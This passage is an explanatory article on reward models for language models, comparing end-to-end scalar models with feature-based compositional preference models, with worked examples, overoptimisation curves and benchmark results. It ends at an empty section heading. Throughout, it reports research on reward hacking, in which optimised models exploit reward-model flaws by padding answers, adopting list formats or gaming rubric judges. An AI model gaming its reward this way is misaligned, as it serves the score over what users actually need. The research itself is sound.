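# Feature-based and end-to-end reward models: robustness and generalisation

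## What a reward model is and the two ways to build one

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to track how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train language models towards responses that score well, and to pick the best of several drafts when a model is in use. Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores.

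A program can judge some tasks without a learned model, for example by comparing a sum with the known answer or running code against its tests. But most requests have no correct answer to check against. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) includes two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader may well prefer one, but a program can't look up which is better.

People also cannot read everything that training produces. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model to do mathematics, describes a run that sampled 64 responses to each question. The pool held about 144,000 questions, so a single pass through it would require some nine million scores. Annotators can supply tens of thousands of comparisons, and the reward model has to extend their judgement to the rest.

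### Fitting scores to comparisons

Annotators usually say which of two responses they prefer, since marks out of ten drift from one annotator to the next. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It supposes that every item has a hidden strength *p*, and that a judge picks item 1 over item 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a neural network, so practitioners write p as eʳ and let the network output r, which can be any number. Dividing through by e^r₁ gives the usual form:

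P(a person prefers response 1 to response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives response 1 a score of 1.5 and response 2 a score of 0.5, the difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of judges would choose response 1.

Training compares this prediction with the annotator's choice. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. If the annotator chose response 1, the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the annotator chose response 2, it is −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and the correction to the score difference is nearly three times as large. Over the whole dataset, these corrections move the scores towards values that predict the annotators' choices. Lambert notes that practitioners mostly stop after one pass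 through the data to avoid overfitting.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a reward of 1.5 means nothing by itself. The comparisons also record only which response annotators preferred, not why. If annotators prefer accurate responses, and the accurate responses in the dataset happen to be long, a network can lower its loss by rewarding length.

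### One medical answer, two designs

For example, a user might ask, "Can I take ibuprofen and paracetamol together?" Response A is "Most adults can take both at the normal doses. Check with a pharmacist first if you have kidney disease or a stomach ulcer." Response B is "Yes, that's always fine."

An end-to-end reward model is a single network trained on preference data to output one score. Developers usually build one by adding a small linear layer, called a scalar head, to an existing language model. The scalar head converts the network's internal state at the last token into a number. For the two responses, the model might return 1.5 and 0.5. B may have scored lower because it overstates its case, or only because it is short, but the network's intermediate steps have no labels to show which.

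A feature-based reward model first scores several named properties of the response and then combines those scores. With invented numbers, each measured in standard deviations above or below an average response, it might work like this:

| Feature | Weight | Response A | Response B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual accuracy | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Enough detail | 0.3 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Readability | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
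| Weighted sum | | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The difference is again 1, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 73% of judges prefer A. The same formula can also be used to fit the weights to human choices. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) does this with logistic regression, after a prompted language model has scored the features. Other designs use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria usually written for one prompt. A grader marks each criterion as met or not met.

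The feature-based design has three parts, each of which can fail even when the other two work: the choice of features, the extractor that scores them, and the aggregation rule that combines the scores.

- **Choice of features.** Suppose the person adds that they have already swallowed twenty tablets today. The table has no row for urgency, so a response that sends them to hospital earns nothing for doing so.
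- **Extractor.** A language model serving as grader may accept a wrong dose because the response states it with confidence. The weights then apply to a false number.
- **Aggregation.** Imagine a response C that gives a wrong dose in a long and beautifully clear explanation, and suppose the extractor correctly scores it −1.0 for accuracy, 3.0 for detail and 2.0 for readability. Its weighted sum is −0.6 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.5, which beats response B. A weighted sum lets detail pay for error.

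An end-to-end model can overrate response C as well. Its developer then has one wrong number and no intermediate scores to inspect.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

In both designs, the score is a stand-in for what people want. The score being optimised is usually called the *proxy reward*, and a more trusted score used to check whether quality has improved is called the *gold reward*. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the intended task better. Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised model gets better at earning the proxy reward even on new prompts, but a higher proxy reward no longer means that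 the model is closer to the intended goal.

The experimental set-up behind these terms comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators, because collecting new human judgements at every stage of optimisation would have cost too much. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels and kept the rest as a test set. They could then optimise against a proxy as much as they liked and measure the gold score without paying for human judgements.

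A gold model is convenient, but it is a neural network with quirks of its own, and in this case it had the same architecture as the proxies. Such experiments measure how far a proxy diverges from one fixed model. Where the two models make the same mistakes, the measured gap will be too small.

### Two ways to apply pressure

Best-of-n sampling does not change the language model. The developer draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n makes it more likely that the sample includes responses the reward model scores highly, including ones it scores highly by mistake.

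Researchers measure how far this selection moves the output with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over responses from the optimised system, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become than it was under the original model. For best-of-n sampling the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms, so that the unit is the nat. A short argument produces it. Rank all possible responses by reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that an ordinary draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n draws lands below a point u with probability uⁿ, which makes it n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as an ordinary draw to land at u. The average logarithm of that ratio has two pieces: log n, and (n − 1) times the average of log u, which works out at −1/n.

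For n = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. For n = 256, it gives about 4.5. A typical selected response is roughly 6 times as likely as it was before selection at n = 16, and roughly 95 times as likely at n = 256. Pressure therefore grows slowly with the number of samples, since taking sixteen times as many adds 2.7 nats.

These figures are upper limits. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, gives an upper bound on the true divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most return the better one every time, which is a shift of log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is close when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice in n draws, as with long free text, but it can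 overstate the shift for one-line answers like response B. Beirami and colleagues also showed that the selected response beats a single ordinary draw, by the reward model's own scores, at most n/(n + 1) of the time. That limit is 94% at n = 16 and 99.6% at n = 256, so most of the increase comes by n = 16.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that high-scoring responses become more likely. One widely used algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For each prompt, it draws a group of responses from the current model and scores them. It then calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four answers to the medical question score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is about 0.71, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every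 token of a response becomes more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. To limit each update, a clipping rule stops pushing a token once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction, and a penalty term discourages KL divergence from a reference copy of the model. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network of similar size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves the memory that network would need. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, scores of 1.02, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.00 produce the same advantages as 2, 1, 1 and 0, so a tiny and perhaps accidental preference in the reward model can affect training as much as a large one. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves the division out.

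Optimisation pressure is hard to compare between best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence from the original model than best-of-n does for the same change in reward. Best-of-n searches close to the original model, and its divergence grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from where the last one ended, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different optimisation methods, though it works well within a single method. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead. Best-of-16 is a mild test of a reward model, and working well there does not show that the model will work well in a long reinforcement learning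 run.

### Three meanings of robustness

Papers call reward models robust in at least three senses, and a design can have one of these properties without the others.

One is stability when the training data are resampled. Go and colleagues use "robustness" this way in one of their experiments. They train two reward models of the same design on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, pick the best of n responses with one, and check whether the other gives that response a similar score. A wide gap means that the scores depend heavily on which comparisons were sampled. Stability is useful only if the reward model is also informative, because a function that simply counted words would show no gap despite having learned nothing from either set.

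Out-of-distribution accuracy is a reward model's accuracy on prompts or responses unlike those used to train or tune it. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) reports a test that alters responses in four ways and measures how far the win rate falls. The win rate is an average over a set of pairs, the share in which the preferred response still gets the higher score. Reward models trained on a single preference dataset lost accuracy under these changes, and a small amount of extra training data, built to expose the model's failures, reduced the drop.

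Resistance to exploitation is harder to obtain, because optimisation pushes the language model towards the reward model's errors. A reward model that ranks 95% of pairs correctly can still fail badly if the language model learns to produce outputs like those in the other 5%. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this by training a new reward model with new data aimed at the behaviours that a language model had exploited during training. The old and new reward models had similar mean accuracy on the test set. The language model hacked the new one as well, mostly in ways that had not appeared with the old one.

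Held-out accuracy has some value as a guide. Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with equal loss on held-out data would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever combination of model size and data produced that loss, and their best-of-1000 results weakly supported this. The two findings are compatible, because loss on held-out pairs may roughly indicate how much optimisation a reward model will withstand but give little indication of where it will fail.

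### The case for each design

One advantage of end-to-end models is that a network trained on whole judgements can learn qualities nobody thought to list, such as tact towards a frightened patient. It also improves with size and data. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models reached higher gold scores, as did those with more training data, once they had more than about 2,000 comparisons.

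By contrast, Go and colleagues argue that features chosen in advance provide useful prior knowledge. The fitted part of their model has only 14 adjustable weights, so it can fit few accidental patterns in the preference data, and a person can see which feature determined a score. However, the feature extractor is itself a large language model, so an optimiser that cannot exploit the weights may exploit the extractor instead.

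*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), makes a broader argument called the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Human goals depend on many properties, and training compresses them into a single score or a pass-or-fail verdict. Very different responses, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, then receive the same reward, and strong optimisation drifts towards whichever is easier to produce.

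This is an argument against relying on one opaque number, but not necessarily for named features. Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of human feedback, AI feedback and automatic checkers, and they list rubric grading among the settings in which a model can learn to game its judge. A feature-based model keeps its properties separate only until the aggregation step, and the optimiser usually receives only the total. Response C's reward of 0.5, for example, does not show that the dose was wrong.

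## How end-to-end reward models fail and how they have been improved

### How a shortcut forms

A scalar head outputs a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's final internal state. That state holds information about many properties of a response, such as length, formatting, tone and agreement with the user. It may also hold information about whether the response is correct, if the underlying language model can distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones.

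Suppose the state contained only two numbers, accuracy and length, and the preferred response in every training pair was one unit more accurate and one unit longer. The difference in scores would be the accuracy weight plus the length weight, and the loss would depend only on this sum. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 would therefore fit the data equally well. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls this causal ambiguity.

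Quality has little effect on which of these solutions training reaches. In this simple model, gradient descent from zero increases each weight in proportion to how much its input differs between the two responses. If the network's state encodes length twice as strongly as accuracy, the length weight grows twice as large, and length contributes four times as much to the score difference. Length and bullet points are easier to detect than a wrong drug dose, which takes knowledge to check, so training probably favours the shortcut from the start.

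Real datasets include some pairs in which the better response is shorter, and these shift weight back towards accuracy. Any weight left on length does little harm while longer responses are better on average. But a response that is one unit less accurate than average and three units longer scores −2 with all the weight on accuracy, +2 with equal weights and +6 with all the weight on length. Optimisation favours responses like this one, and padding is easier to produce than correct answers. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Wang and colleagues call surface traits like length "survivor features" because they survive the compression into one score.

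### The feature imprint study

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured which properties raise the scores of a real reward model. It compared two versions of a 435-million-parameter model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The earlier version was trained on three general datasets, and the later one was also trained on an Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs intended to teach helpfulness and harmlessness.

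GPT-4 Turbo labelled every response for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the targets, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoilers" that the reward model might learn by accident. The researchers then regressed the reward scores on these labels, with a separate constant for each pair to control for the prompt. Each coefficient, called a feature imprint, estimates how many points a response gains from having the feature when the other features stay the same.

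The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier version of the model to 2.09 in the later one, whose scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Preference training therefore moved the scores towards the intended target, but eloquence still had more than half of its earlier effect.

The later model agreed with the human choice on 74% of pairs, up from 57% for the earlier version. It disagreed on the other 26%, even though it had been trained on this dataset, and on 8% of all pairs it was wrong where the earlier version had been right. Shortcuts do not explain all of these errors. Among the pairs where GPT-4 Turbo's labels distinguished the two responses, they matched the human choice 86% of the time when both versions of the reward model had been right, but only 34% when both had been wrong. Some human labels may be noise, or GPT-4 Turbo and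 the reward model may make the same mistake.

A regression cannot show that a feature causes a higher score, so Revel and colleagues also ran a rewriting test. They used a second language model to change the style of a random 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning, then analysed the pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had not changed. Agreement with the human choice fell to 71%. Only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by 13% when rewriting made the preferred response less positive, and by 12% when it made the rejected response more positive.

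### The overoptimisation curves

Effects of this size look minor on a fixed dataset, but an optimiser can amplify them. In the gold-model experiments described earlier, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward R follows a simple curve for each optimisation method. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the curves are

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

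Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold reward would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or roughly best-of-1,400. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it later predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

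They also distinguished two reasons why a proxy can mislead. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, selecting responses with high proxy scores would partly select for high noise. If the gold reward and the noise had equal variances, the gold reward would rise by half as much as the proxy. In general it would rise more slowly than the proxy, but under their assumptions about the noise it would never fall. It did fall, and they mainly attributed this to responses so far from the training data that the proxy's learned correlations no longer held.

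Larger reward models had a smaller β, which Gao and colleagues interpret as greater robustness. The coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data. Training a small reward model for four passes over the same comparisons did not improve the gold reward, but training it for one pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The size of the language model being optimised mattered little, as the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. A KL penalty did not help in their setting, where it had about the same effect as stopping the training early.

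*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar curve in methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold reward, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not eliminate the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so removing one known shortcut may not be enough.

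*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If the gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, an optimiser can do no better than pick the best response it has information about, and the expected maximum of m such draws grows roughly with √(2 log m). A KL budget of K nats similarly limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly with the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Developers should raise the KL budget only in proportion to log M, because a larger budget risks overoptimisation.

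Extra data therefore brings slow returns. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over that range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 80.3% for a curve in √M. A curve in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside the dataset. Real reward models generalise to new responses, and the derivation does not rule out a design that generalises better.

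### Ensembles and their shared errors

One fix is to train several reward models and combine their scores, so that a response must exploit errors in more than one of them to score well. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this with five language models that differed only in their pretraining random seed. They fine-tuned each five times on the same preferences, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

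The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less on the two preference tasks, but they disagreed much more about the responses that optimisation selected. Two models from different pretraining runs chose different best-of-16 responses more than half the time.

Combining reward models into an ensemble improved best-of-n selection on a task of summarising Reddit posts. With a single reward model, the selected summaries beat the original model's 85.3% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five models from one pretraining run, and to 90% with an ensemble from five different pretraining runs.

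But the ensembles shared some errors, and reinforcement learning exploited them. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were in list format. After training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but far from the training data all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

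Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this into a formula. If J reward models have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With five models and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls to 0.6σ². Adding more models with the same correlation cannot bring it below 0.5σ².

They also proved that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If every member overrates lists by the same amount, the scores are the same as accurate members would give if lists really were better. The members agree in both cases, so low disagreement does not prove safety. A developer needs an outside measure of quality to tell the cases apart.

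### Protecting what the network already knows

A new scalar head starts with random weights, and the early updates it causes can damage useful features the network learned in pretraining. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a design called GRM, which keeps the original text-prediction head and trains it alongside the scalar head. The total loss is a weighted sum of the usual preference loss and a text-generation loss. In the simplest version, the text-generation loss falls as the network assigns a higher probability to the preferred response. Both heads use the same internal state, so the network has to keep the information it needs to write text.

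Yang and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on one preference dataset and tested it on HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which contains human judgements of answers to a set of test questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent after training on 400,000 or 40,000 pairs.

| Reward model | Original dataset, 400K | HHH-Alignment, 400K | HHH-Alignment, 40K | MT-Bench, 400K | MT-Bench, 40K |
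| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard scalar model | 72.1 | 73.4 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 69.1 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 71.1 |
| GRM, simplest version | 73.2 | 79.8 | 78.7 | 73.4 | 73.0 |

GRM scored only about one point higher than standard training on the original dataset but more than six points higher on HHH-Alignment, and its scores fell little with 90% less training data. Freezing the network and training only a new head was worse than standard training on every test set, so the internal features need to adapt to the preference task.

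GRM also held up better under optimisation. With 7-billion-parameter reward models and best-of-n sampling up to n = 405, GRM reached a gold score of about 1.5, against 0.5 for the standard model. Under PPO, the standard model's gold score soon began to fall while GRM's kept rising. However, the gold model was trained on the same dataset that supplied the proxies' prompts and responses, so the models are more likely to share mistakes. On the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, a widely used set of response pairs, GRM raised the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 38.0% to 42.1%, which is still worse than guessing. GRM also failed a later out-of-distribution test in the paper on SMORM, a reward model that also predicts named attributes.

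### Cleaner preference data

The largest reported gains came from changing the data without changing the loss. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked a small set of labels, using search engines for facts and running code where needed. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. In each round, the researchers looked for new pairs resembling those their current reward model got wrong. In the second stage, trained reward models and language models filtered the remaining pairs automatically.

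Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the starting model, while about 290,000 pairs from the curated mixture were enough to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The final model, which has 8 billion parameters and uses only the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

Cleaner data also reduced the influence of style. RM-Bench compares correct and incorrect responses written in different styles, and in its hard condition the incorrect response has the more attractive style. The older 70-billion-parameter model's score fell from 80.0% in the normal condition to 54.0% in the hard one, while the new model's fell from 95.0% to 86.5%. The training data do not explain the whole improvement, because a reward model of the same size trained on the same pairs, but built on a different language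 model, Qwen3, scored only 70.1% in the hard condition.

When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also saw a list of desired attributes and a guideline for that pair, and 3.2 points with the full checking procedure. Developers can therefore use named features to improve preference labels without making the reward model calculate its score from them.

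### Reasoning before scoring

Generative reward models write text before giving a verdict. The text may discuss accuracy or tone, but the model does not have to score a fixed list of properties, so most are closer to the end-to-end design than the feature-based one.

The extra reasoning helps most where correctness takes work to check. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with objectively right answers, Liu and colleagues' best 8-billion-parameter scalar model, trained on the 26 million curated pairs, scored 80.0%. o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, scored 86.2% at its highest effort setting. The scalar model did better on knowledge questions (76.6% to 67.5%) but much worse on coding (78.6% to 100%). Newer reasoning models are much stronger than o3-mini, so the gap on such tasks has probably grown.

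The size of a reasoning reward model also seems to matter. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that one with 7 billion parameters did worse on average than even the weaker scalar models in the comparison, while large ones were better at detecting subtle errors.

A reward model that ranks responses well does not always provide a good training signal. *RRC* (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter language model on the same preference data. The generative one ranked responses much better, but brought only marginal improvements when used for rewards in reinforcement learning. Its reward was the probability of the word expressing the preference, which the paper argues is a poor measure of how good a response is.

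*Think, then Score* (2026) combines the two approaches in a reward model for video. The network writes its reasoning, then a separate scoring module produces a number. During part of training, random masking stops the scoring module from relying on the written reasoning alone. The combined model had the best results on most of the benchmarks tested, both in and out of distribution. It could also give different scores to videos that generative models had rated identically.

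Scalar models were still competitive in 2026. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) notes that most of the top models on benchmarks such as RewardBench are classifiers with a scalar output. On the paper's own mathematical reasoning questions, however, generative models did better, and most classifiers scored only about 70%. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists the Qwen3-based Skywork model at 93.7 on RewardBench and 82.6 on RM-Bench, compared with 91.6 and 81.9 for a 2026 generative system of the same size.

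These rankings warrant some caution. Liu and colleagues found that raising a reward model's RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably improve its results elsewhere. Benchmarks of fixed pairs also don't test whether a reward model stays accurate when a policy is optimised against it.

### What a feature bottleneck would cost

A feature-based model must give the same reward to any two responses with the same feature scores. Suppose two replies to a frightened patient are equally accurate, detailed and readable, and 80% of judges prefer the gentler one. A model with only those three features has to predict 50%, for an average loss of 0.69. An end-to-end model that detects gentleness can reduce the loss to 0.50. More comparisons will not close the gap, because none of the three features measures gentleness. Adding a feature for gentleness would close it, but someone first has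 to notice that gentleness matters.

The strongest argument for the end-to-end design is that better data can reduce its errors, including its dependence on style, but cannot restore what a fixed list of features leaves out. Liu and colleagues' results give this argument some support. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, their 8-billion-parameter scalar model averaged 84.1, against 82.1 for LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter system that uses rubrics. The scalar model's largest lead was in checking whether a response followed precise instructions (66.2 to 54.4). LMUnit was better on factual accuracy (87.2 to 84.6) and on questions with several equally good answers (90.1 to 81.2). The two systems also differ in size and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rubrics.

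The bottleneck can also remove information that a developer doesn't want to affect the reward. A feature list that omits gentleness may also omit bullet points, and then bullet points can raise the reward only by inflating the extractor's scores for other features.

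## Scoring named features and fitting a few weights

Go and colleagues deliberately accepted this bottleneck in their compositional preference models (CPMs), which score every response on the same 14 features and learn only how much weight to give each one. They compared CPMs with an end-to-end reward model built on the same language model and trained on the same human comparisons, so theirs is the clearest direct test of whether named features help.

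### How a compositional preference model works

Thirteen of the features are questions for a language model. They cover helpfulness, specificity, understanding of the user's intent, factuality, ease of understanding, relevance, readability, enough detail, bias, attention to the user's individual preferences, repetition, attention to context, and excessive length. The fourteenth is the number of tokens in the response, which a program can count.

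Scoring a response takes three steps:

1. The extractor receives 13 separate prompts, each containing the conversation and one question, and answers each with a number from 1 to 10. For factuality, 1 means "egregiously incorrect" and 10 means "fully correct". Undesirable features run in the same direction, so a 10 for bias means that the response is not biased at all.
2. A program standardises each number by subtracting that feature's average over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. An average response therefore scores 0 on every feature.
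3. The program multiplies each standardised score by its weight and adds up the results.

Only the weights need training. For each pair of responses in the preference data, the program subtracts one set of feature scores from the other, and logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the annotators' choices:

P(a person prefers response 1 to response 2) = σ(λ · (r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the lists of 14 feature scores, and λ is the list of weights. The dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding the products. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the reward limited to a weighted sum. A penalty on large weights reduces the model's reliance on features that add little.

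The extractor itself never changes. Go and colleagues built one version with GPT-3.5 and another with Flan-T5-XL, an open model with 3 billion parameters.

### The Java example

One of the paper's prompts asks, "What things can I create with java programming?" The first response is a sentence explaining that Java is a language for creating applications that run on a computer. The second is the single word "Robots". With GPT-3.5 as the extractor, the three features with the largest weights give these results:

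| Feature | Weight | Score, sentence | Score, "Robots" | Weight × score, sentence | Weight × score, "Robots" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.125 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.215 | −0.018 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 1.690 | −0.569 | 0.316 | −0.106 |
| Sum | | | | 0.83 | 0.00 |

The difference is 0.83, and σ(0.83) ≈ 0.70, so these three features alone predict that 70% of people would prefer the sentence. The paper also gives scores for readability and attention to context. Both responses have the same readability score, so readability doesn't change the difference. Attention to context adds 0.10, which raises the prediction to about 72%. The remaining nine features would shift the prediction again.

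A developer can use the same arithmetic to see why a bad response scored well. In another example, a user asks about the history of the Mona Lisa, and one response attributes the painting to "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" in the late 18th century. GPT-3.5 gave this response a factuality score of 0.278, which is above average, and a detail score of 1.901. Its reward on the three main features is 0.71, of which 0.45 comes from detail.

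### What the weights mean

These are all the weights fitted on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between AI assistants' replies:

| Feature | GPT-3.5 as extractor | Flan-T5-XL as extractor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Length in tokens | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| Specificity | 0.094 | 0.106 |
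| Not biased | 0.086 | 0.178 |
| Relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| Considers context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Not too long | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| Not repetitive | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Understands intent | −0.008 | 0.024 |
| Considers individual preferences | −0.056 | −0.042 |

The two orderings agree only weakly, with a rank correlation of about 0.27. Detail and factuality come second and third in both, but helpfulness drops from first to ninth and readability changes sign. Go and colleagues nevertheless describe the orderings as generally consistent, except for a few features.

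Most of the features are positively correlated, so quite different sets of weights can produce similar totals. A weight of −0.120 on readability therefore shows only that, with this extractor and the other 13 scores held fixed, a lower readability score was associated with being chosen. It does not show that people dislike readable answers. The same ambiguity arises in an end-to-end model when accuracy and length rise together in the training data.

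The weights are more informative about how much the model penalises factual errors. The factuality scores in the paper's examples run from −0.851 to 1.690 in nine equal steps, so these two values are evidently 1 and 10 on the original scale. The factuality weight is 0.187, so moving from one end to the other changes the reward by 0.187 × 2.54, or about 0.48. If two responses differed only in their factuality scores, the model would predict that just 62% of people prefer the fully correct one to the egregiously incorrect one. An extra 4.7 standard deviations of length would cancel the whole penalty. Another feature penalises excessive length, but its weight is only 0.016.

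### Why a few weights should resist noise

A model's error on new data comes mainly from variance, which results from training on one particular sample, and bias, which results from the limits of the model's form. Fitting fewer weights usually lowers variance and raises bias.

To estimate the first effect roughly, suppose the features were independent and most choices were close to even. The standard error of each weight after N comparisons would then be about √(2/N), which is 0.14 after 100 comparisons, 0.06 after 500 and 0.014 after 10,000. The largest GPT-3.5 weight is about 0.25, so it would be very uncertain after 100 comparisons but fairly well determined after 500. Correlated features make the errors larger, and the penalty on large weights makes them smaller. This calculation does not apply to a 3-billion-parameter network, which has enough capacity to fit accidental patterns in 10,000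 pairs.

The price is that the reward can only be a weighted sum of the listed features. Suppose the true reward is λ\* · r\* + u, where r\* holds the true feature values, λ\* holds the ideal weights and u is whatever part of quality lies outside the features. The CPM returns λ · r, and its error is

λ · r − (λ\* · r\* + u) = (λ − λ\*) · r + λ\* · (r − r\*) − u

The first term is error in the weights, the second is error in the extractor's scores, and the third is quality that the features don't capture. Collecting more comparisons reduces only the first term.

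Go and colleagues argue that having few weights limits reward hacking, but their argument addresses only the first term. An optimiser can still exploit the second through the feature extractor.

Fitting only a few weights also does not protect against errors that are consistent across the training data. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated preferences. They trained small aggregators to predict a rating from ten graders' scores, then corrupted some of the training ratings. The aggregators normally explained about 57% of the variation in the ratings, and still explained over 50% with random noise in 30% of the training data. When half of the simulated annotators consistently rated too high or too low, or avoided extreme scores, the figure fell below 40%. This measure partly penalises ratings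 on the wrong scale, which matters little for a reward model that only has to rank responses correctly. But if annotators consistently favour a bad property that is on the feature list, the fitted weights will favour it too.

### Agreement between separately trained models

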